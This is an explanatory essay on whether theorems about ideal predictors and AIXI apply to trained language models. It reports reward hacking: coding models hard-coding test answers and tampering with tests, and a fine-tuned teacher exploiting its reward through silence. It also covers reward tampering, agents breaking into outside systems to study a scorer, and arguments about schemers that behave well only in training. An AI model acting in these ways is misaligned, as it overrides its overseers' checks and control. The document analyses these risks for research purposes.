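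A rising lower bound also needn't come close to $M(x)$, and forecasts can get worse while the totals they are computed from improve, as the slow programs in the toy case showed. To get from the prior to the model's forecasts, Wan and Mei have to assume that $\bar M$ is already a good approximation. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) reports that a later version of their paper makes this assumption explicit. The 2026 paper also discusses a more modest proposal by Young and Witbrock, who model transformers as bounded approximations of Solomonoff induction.

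Wan and Mei also tested how the choice of worked examples in a model's prompt affects its accuracy at text classification. In all 12 comparisons, examples whose correct label the model had given a low probability led to higher accuracy than examples that were easy for it, by 0.1 to 13.5 percentage points. This may be useful for choosing examples, but it only weakly supports the theory, since many other kinds of learner would also gain more from examples they get wrong.

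### A direct test of 26 models

Zenil and colleagues tested a property that every mixture must have. If a mixture gives some simple predictor a starting weight of 0.10, dominance ensures that the mixture's total log loss exceeds that predictor's by at most $\log_2 10$, or 3.32 bits. Their simple predictor forecasts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far. They tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on streams of digits produced by a known class of programs.

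After 24 symbols, the best model had lost 4.5 bits more than the simple predictor, the median model 36.5 bits more, and the worst 128 bits more. Over 256 symbols, the extra loss of the three best models levelled off between 7 and 13 bits, while that of others kept growing.

The results count against the claim that ordinary language models have the ideal predictor's guarantees on any kind of data. They are less clear for the best three models, whose extra loss of 7 to 13 bits would be expected from a mixture that gave the simple predictor a weight between about 1/128 and 1/8,192. The models also put probability on symbols that the programs never print, perhaps because they learned from ordinary text, where a string of digits soon ends. The test didn't include models above 35 billion parameters, and Zenil and colleagues favour a rival approach based on explicit searches for programs.

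### Whether the universal predictor is a useful ideal

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the comparison. *From AGI to ASI* treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. Sterkenburg asks whether it helps to describe machine learning as progress towards such an ideal. Any computable method approximates some universal prior, so the description would fit whatever methods the field developed.

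Sterkenburg also asks whether researchers *should* aim for the ideal. He thinks the advice to approximate it amounts to little more than including as many hypotheses as possible, with no guidance on which to include first when computing power is limited. He finds Mingard and colleagues' result interesting, but thinks that calling a preference for Lempel–Ziv simplicity a stand-in for "the" universal prior adds nothing useful. Researchers still have to find out which data that preference suits.

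The best reply is that the ideal becomes informative once someone fixes a reference machine. Grau-Moya and colleagues used the ideal to design training data, and they can measure what improves when they allow longer programs, more steps and larger networks. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) review this line of work in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* and argue that predicting varied data teaches a network to carry out approximate Bayesian inference about its current task. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes an ideal learner that is also uncertain about which universal machine produced its data. The paper answers an earlier version of Sterkenburg's critique by suggesting that this ideal could guide approximations, but concedes that it is just as incomputable and may be just as impractical.

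Li and Teng's results strengthen the reply because they rank approximations by a single number, $\eta$, but that ranking is for average performance on a fixed training mixture. If two reference machines have 200-bit compilers in both directions, switching between them can multiply the term with $\eta$ by up to $4^{200}$, or about $10^{120}$. The reply gives researchers a reason to study the ideal, but a user still has to ask Sterkenburg's question of whether the training data and architecture suit this camera.

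### Where a network departs from the ideal

A universal predictor can run a program for as long as it needs before forecasting the next bit, but a transformer passes each symbol through a fixed number of layers. It might need 1,000 layers to imitate a 1,000-step program one step at a time. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that shortcuts exist for some computations. For simple machines with a fixed number of internal states, the depth needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so multiplying the steps by 1,000 adds about ten layers, up to a constant factor. A model can also write out intermediate steps and read them back, which gives it more computation before its final answer. Even so, a network will usually have to replace the camera's physics with a shortcut, which may fail in situations that training didn't cover.

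Bayes' rule also gives a protection that training lacks. If the intended hypothesis has predicted every bit with certainty, its share of the mixture never falls, however little it has mattered so far. *Gradient descent*, the usual training method, adjusts all the parameters together to reduce the loss on the current examples. It reserves no minimum weight for a hypothesis that rarely matters. A network may still update much like Bayes' rule as it reads a new sequence, as the context-tree results suggest, but only to the extent that it learned to do so in training.

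Networks with different architectures can make different forecasts even when they are trained on the same data. Grau-Moya and colleagues trained all their networks on sequences of at most 256 symbols and then tested them on sequences of 1,024. On the context-tree data, LSTMs continued to predict well but transformers didn't, although the largest transformer had been the best network at the original length. So if a camera has been running for longer than any training sequence, its user can't tell from the training data alone how well the network will predict.

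Finally, a network's parameters usually stay fixed after training, so it can learn about a new camera only from the part of the record that fits in its input, whereas the ideal predictor uses the entire record. Grau-Moya and colleagues note that a language model's training data have a practical advantage over random programs, because people wrote the data and they resemble the tasks people care about. This makes the network more useful for common questions, but a rare fault in the user's valve may have no close match in the data.

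## Which conclusions about ideal agents hold for trained systems

A proof about the universal predictor relies on particular features of that predictor. A trained network may have some of these features and lack others, so its user can't assume that a result about the ideal carries over, or that it doesn't. The user can check a result in four steps:

1. State exactly what the result claims about the ideal.
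2. List the premises that its proof uses.
3. Check each premise in the trained system.
4. Look for direct evidence of the conclusion in trained systems.

The proof of Solomonoff induction's error bound relies on the weight the predictor initially gives the true source. Gradient descent assigns no such weight, so the proof doesn't cover trained networks. The bound might still hold for them for some other reason, but Zenil and colleagues' test of language models is evidence against that.

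### Staying close to an imitator

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. They first train it to predict text that people wrote, which produces a *base model*. They then fine-tune it with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts the model to earn a higher numerical reward. The reward never captures exactly what the developers want, so they limit how far the fine-tuned model can move from the base model. Because the base model imitates people, they hope that a model close to it won't do anything people wouldn't do.

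The usual measure of distance is the *KL divergence* of the fine-tuned model $\pi$ from the base model $\beta$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the base model behaves in some way with probability $q$, a fine-tuned model can behave that way every time while diverging from the base model by $\ln(1/q)$. A limit of 10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) therefore lets the fine-tuned model reliably do what the base model does once in 22,000 attempts, and a limit of 20 nats extends this to what the base model does once in 485 million.

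The limit on divergence from the base model excludes any action to which the base model gives zero probability, because the divergence would then be infinite. But the base model only approximates the people it imitates. Suppose these people never open a certain valve, and the base model, though an excellent imitation, opens it with probability 0.001. A fine-tuned model that copies the base model exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes opens the valve.

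In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that this gap can be dangerous when the base model is a universal predictor. Take any event that has never happened and has a short description. For every hypothesis about how people behave, there is another that agrees with it until the event happens, and then follows a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. Like *Switch* in the toy case, this other hypothesis fits all the data so far. It is longer by at most

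$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K\bigl(v\,\xi(x)\bigr)+d$$

bits. Here $U$ is the function that the fine-tuned model maximises, $E$ is the event, $v$ is the reward it aims for, $\xi(x)$ is the probability that the mixture gave to the history so far, and $d$ is a small constant. The third term is the hardest to interpret, but $v$ can be adjusted to give the product a short description, possibly at the cost of some reward.

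After the event, hypotheses that switch to the high-reward policy therefore have at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ of the mixture's weight. If $\Delta$ is 60 bits, a fine-tuned model can switch with certainty at a total divergence of at most about 42 nats, even if the people in the training data would never have behaved that way.

More training data hardly helps. It increases $\Delta$ only by including more of the simplest events, and the description length of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

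Measuring distance by the total difference in probability would be worse. If developers limited that difference to 1 per cent, the model could shift 1 per cent of its probability to a disastrous action, even if the base model were a perfect imitation.

The theorem applies to a trained system only if the base model behaves like a mixture over all programs and the training method can find the high-reward policy. A language model is not an explicit mixture, and it may assign the switch a probability far above or below $2^{-60}$. The theorem is worrying only if very high reward is a bad sign, for example because the surest way to get it is to take control of the reward.

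### A teacher who stops talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. They fine-tuned it to play a teacher in a written conversation, while the base model played the student. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

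They built the network so that its total divergence from the base model over a conversation could not exceed a fixed budget, instead of using the usual penalty for each token. They ran three experiments with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats. They discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its model had learned to earn much less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student is scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5, so the teacher gets a steady reward when both stay silent. The teacher used much of its budget early in the conversation to establish the silence. After that, the base model also assigned high probability to silence, so continuing it used little more of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a budget of 10 nats,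 it was silent only part of the time.

Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo to compare pairs of conversations. It usually preferred the one with less fine-tuning.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
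| 10-nat model against 20-nat model | 10-nat model, 82.3% | 10-nat model, 85.7% |

They also lengthened the conversation without changing the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies remained about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. A low average divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that the teacher will behave like the base model in a long conversation.

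Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 training conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. If they are right, the 10-nat model is within 10 nats of the base model but further than that from the people who wrote the data.

The experiment is good evidence that a limit on divergence can allow simple behaviour that people don't show. It is weaker evidence for the theorem's explanation. In the theorem, high-reward policies are simple because a short program can search for them, whereas silence is simple anyway, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The effect also doesn't require a universal prior, since a much narrower predictor would also predict another empty reply after several in a row. So the experiment supports applying a modest conclusion to trained systems, that closeness to an imitator doesn't guarantee human-like behaviour. Neither the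 experiment nor the theorem establishes that a trained model would use an unprecedented event to take control.

Cohen and colleagues propose instead measuring the divergence from a cautious imitator that follows the same rule as the learner that defers. If the true model of the demonstrator is among the cautious imitator's leading hypotheses, any model within a given distance of this imitator is also within that distance of the demonstrator. But nobody has a practical way to approximate this imitator for a large language model, so the experiment didn't test their proposal.

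### Interfering with the reward

Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it correctly predicts a camera's next frame. It could earn more by learning about the scene, or by covering the lens, since black frames are easy to predict.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would have a reason to intervene in how its reward is provided. People send a reward to indicate that the world is in a good state, but the agent has to work out what the reward was for. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can refute this.

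The agent might test this idea even if it considers it unlikely. Suppose forecasting the real scene earns a reward of 0.6 per frame. Under one hypothesis, with a weight of 0.9, people would notice a covered lens and give no reward. Under another, with a weight of 0.1, reward depends only on how well the forecast matches the frame, so a covered lens earns 1. Covering the lens for one frame has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. But if the second hypothesis is true, keeping the lens covered for the remaining 1,000 frames would earn about 400 more than forecasting the real scene, which adds about 40 to the expected reward. The agent therefore covers the lens for one frame, provided it expects to be able to uncover it again and expects that nobody will switch it off.

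Cohen and colleagues also argue that, to make near-maximal reward almost certain for a long time, an agent has to control whatever could threaten its hardware, including people. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for a general audience in The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

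The argument has at least three premises: the agent chooses actions for the reward it expects from them, it plans far ahead, and it can intervene in how it receives the reward. AIXI meets the first by definition, because its formula maximises only reward. It is much less clear whether a trained network meets it.

### Whether trained agents pursue reward

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks trained systems need not seek reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward changes the network by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This mostly strengthens the computations for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that pressing the button changes its network, but nothing in its training has made it want the button pressed. It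 may even avoid pressing the button itself, since that could train it to press buttons and leave the rubbish on the floor.

A common reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the goal in a training game is the only red object, training rewards the pursuit of red objects as much as the pursuit of reward. Evolution similarly selected for genetic fitness, but people don't generally try to maximise theirs.

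Turner also argues that theorems about reinforcement learning don't settle whether trained agents will seek reward. Some prove that an algorithm converges to the policy with the most reward, but only if the agent explores enough to find it. An agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself, so no sensible agent explores like that. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but sees no reason to think that real agents trained by reinforcement learning approach AIXI as they improve.

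This argument is narrower than its title suggests. Turner later specified that it was about methods that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern objected that a broad range of other reinforcement learning algorithms do optimise reward. For instance, AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches ahead for moves that lead to a win. Such a system resembles AIXI more closely than the methods Turner had in mind do.

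Turner has also withdrawn one supporting argument, that an agent would form other goals before it knew what reward was. A language model has read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any reasoning it does about reward.

Another reply, from a comment below *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, is that developers now train the same model on many kinds of task, which makes it more likely to pursue reward than a model trained on a single game. A red object can stand in for reward in one game, but the more varied the tasks, the fewer things apart from reward accompany success in all of them. However, "whatever the checker for this task will accept" also accompanies success in every task, and a model can pursue that without pursuing the reward signal itself.

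### What the exploits show

Some trained models exploit the way people score them. By 2025, for example, coding models sometimes wrote the expected answers to a program's tests into the program instead of making it work, or tampered with the tests. These exploits show that trained models don't always do what their developers intended. But we can't tell from them whether a model was pursuing reward, because a model whose goal is only to make its program pass the tests would do the same.

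Turner cites an experiment that tests interference more directly. Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model gradually towards rewriting its own reward function, and the model did so in far fewer than 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. The low rate is evidence against a general drive to seize the reward, at least in that model, but it doesn't show that a more capable model would refrain.

In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on agents that had broken into an outside company's systems during a security test. METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. This is closer to the behaviour that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne predict, because the agents went outside their task to study how people would judge their work. Their motive is still unclear, because the scorer decided whether they passed, and an agent that wanted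 only to pass would also want to know how the scorer worked.

A better test would make the model choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward. An agent that consistently chose the reward, across many kinds of task, would meet the first premise. Until such a result exists, the argument about AIXI doesn't apply to trained systems as it stands. The direct evidence does support the more limited claim that capable models look for weaknesses in their scoring, sometimes through unauthorised actions. That behaviour is enough to make a forecaster's score unreliable if the forecaster can affect the camera.

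### Counting possible goals

A *schemer* is an AI that behaves well during training only because this will later help it pursue other goals. A 2023 report by Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses an argument for expecting schemers, and Evan Hubinger has defended a related one. The argument is that almost any long-term goal gives a schemer a reason to behave well in training, whereas relatively few motives would lead a model that isn't a schemer to do so. Since there are more possible schemers, training seems more likely to produce one. Carlsmith also considers a looser version, in which the many ways to be a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously, even without an exact count of them.

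Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the inference because the same kind of counting gives false predictions elsewhere in machine learning. As in the earlier example with 128 inputs, a trained network would do no better than chance on new inputs if every function that fits the training data were equally likely, but networks often generalise well.

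Hubinger replied that a valid argument has to count algorithms, not functions. The universal prior shows what such a count could look like. Suppose the machinery for scheming takes 40 bits and each of $2^{100}$ possible goals takes another 100. Any one schemer then has a weight of only $2^{-140}$, but all of them together have

$$2^{100}\times 2^{-(40+100)}=2^{-40}$$

The length of the goal cancels out, because it doesn't matter which goal the schemer has. Suppose, using invented lengths, that scheming takes 40 bits apart from the goal. Schemers then outweigh a 60-bit honest model by about a million to one, but a 30-bit honest model outweighs them by about a thousand to one. Which has more weight therefore depends not on the number of goals alone but on how much program text scheming and honesty each require, and nobody has measured either.

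Extending the argument from programs to networks requires more premises. Training would have to favour functions roughly according to their description length, and the evidence for this comes mainly from small networks. The order in which a network learns things would also have to matter little. One of Hubinger's critics doubts that there is always a definite fact about which algorithm a network implements, and without such a fact the algorithms can't be counted. A preference for speed would also work against schemers, as it does against Christiano's daemons.

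No theorem or experiment supports applying the counting argument to trained systems. Observing a scheming model would show that scheming happens, but not that the number of possible goals caused it. The rebuttal removes one reason to expect schemers, but it provides no evidence that training avoids them.

### Reasoners with a better prior

Christiano has a different reason for thinking that the problem of agent hypotheses could arise in trained networks. A random program is a poor guess about the world, and an intelligent reasoner who knew nothing about its surroundings could do better, for instance by making the anthropic update. So a short program for such a reasoner could predict the data better than a direct description of the world. The universal predictor would then give most of its weight to the reasoner and, in effect, use the reasoner's prior.

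Christiano expects the same thing to happen when developers fit a large neural network, because a network's prior over functions is also a poor match for what people believe about the world. He worries that the resulting reasoner may answer well only the kinds of question that training checked, or that it may predict well only as long as this serves some unrelated goal. He considers it unclear how serious either problem would be in practice.

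His preferred remedy is to give the outer system a prior so good that no reasoner inside that system could predict better. Nobody yet knows how to write down such a prior or how to get a network to learn it.

The best networks that Grau-Moya and colleagues trained on context-tree data contained a learned prior. This supports the idea that training can produce a learner inside a network, and so that the first step of Christiano's argument applies to trained systems. The networks gave no sign of having goals, and their task didn't require any, so the experiment does not test the step from a learner to an agent that waits for an important decision. For the user with the camera, a learner without goals can still be a problem if its prior suits the training data but not the valve.

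### AIXI as the upper limit

The claim that AIXI is the upper limit of intelligence applies to trained systems more easily than the other conclusions about ideal agents do. The limit holds by definition for every policy, so applying it to a trained network requires no assumptions about how the network works internally or whether it resembles AIXI.

*From AGI to ASI* places AIXI at the upper end of a scale of intelligence, at a point that real systems can only approach. Human-level AI comes first, with roughly the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is much further along and would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The paper treats the scale as an informal guide and doesn't propose measuring Legg–Hutter scores.

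It also explains that, because AIXI is a method of learning, a fair comparison is with a network's architecture together with its training algorithm. Comparing AIXI with a network that has finished training would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a specialised network might do better on a particular benchmark. AIXI is certain to win only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

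A user learns almost nothing from the limit about how well any system will forecast this camera. If the user's world takes 1,000 bits to describe, its weight in the Legg–Hutter score is about $10^{-301}$, so an agent that always makes the right decision in this world could have practically the same score as one that always makes the wrong one. The limit also depends on the reference machine.

*From AGI to ASI* also suggests a route towards the limit. Training a very large network to predict varied data can approximate universal compression, and adding search and planning would follow AIXI's recipe of prediction plus decision-making. The paper treats this as some evidence that present methods could advance a long way without meeting a fundamental theoretical obstacle, but says the arguments are neither complete nor conclusive. It mentions continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning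 as weaknesses of current models. The theorem about AIXI supports the claim about the limit, but not the claim that present methods lead there.

### Whether AIXI is a useful model

In his series of posts *AIXI Agent foundations*, Wyeth proposes the theory of AIXI as a central framework for studying agents, and he thinks researchers should start from it even where it fails. He accepts that many criticisms of AIXI are roughly right, but finds them too informal to be very useful. When mathematicians find that a model fails, they usually try to prove exactly where and why, and he expects that doing this for AIXI would also reveal something about real agents. He also points out that no major approach in machine learning has solved the problem that an agent is part of the world it predicts, so AIXI's failure to solve it is not a special reason to abandon AIXI.

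*The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* compares AIXI with current practice. AIXI combines a hard-to-interpret predictor with an explicit reward. A pretrained language model is a similar kind of predictor, with probabilities that can be inspected, and reinforcement learning then adds a reward. But AIXI plans by computing the expected reward of every course of action, whereas reinforcement learning produces a network that may act without showing a plan. Researchers who use AIXI as a model may therefore overestimate how much they can see of a trained model's reasons.

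One commenter on that post objects that AIXI's goal is part of its definition, so AIXI can't represent the danger that training produces a model with some other goal. The reply is that a false hypothesis can have a similar effect. If AIXI gives too much weight to a wrong account of where its reward comes from, it may act for a long time as if it had the wrong goal, and never take the action that would correct the mistake. This is a fair answer about the agent's outward behavior, but better evidence about the reward would correct AIXI, whereas a model that didn't care about reward would have no reason to change.

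A more general objection is that AIXI solves a different problem from the one developers have. AIXI takes the stream of rewards as given and maximises it. Developers use rewards to produce the behaviour they want, and if a model exploits the reward, they can change it and train the model again. Theorems about AIXI don't account for this correction. The objection is strongest where people can recognise an exploit and recover from it. It is weaker for the user with the camera, who may discover only after acting that the forecaster had learned to score well instead of predicting the valve.
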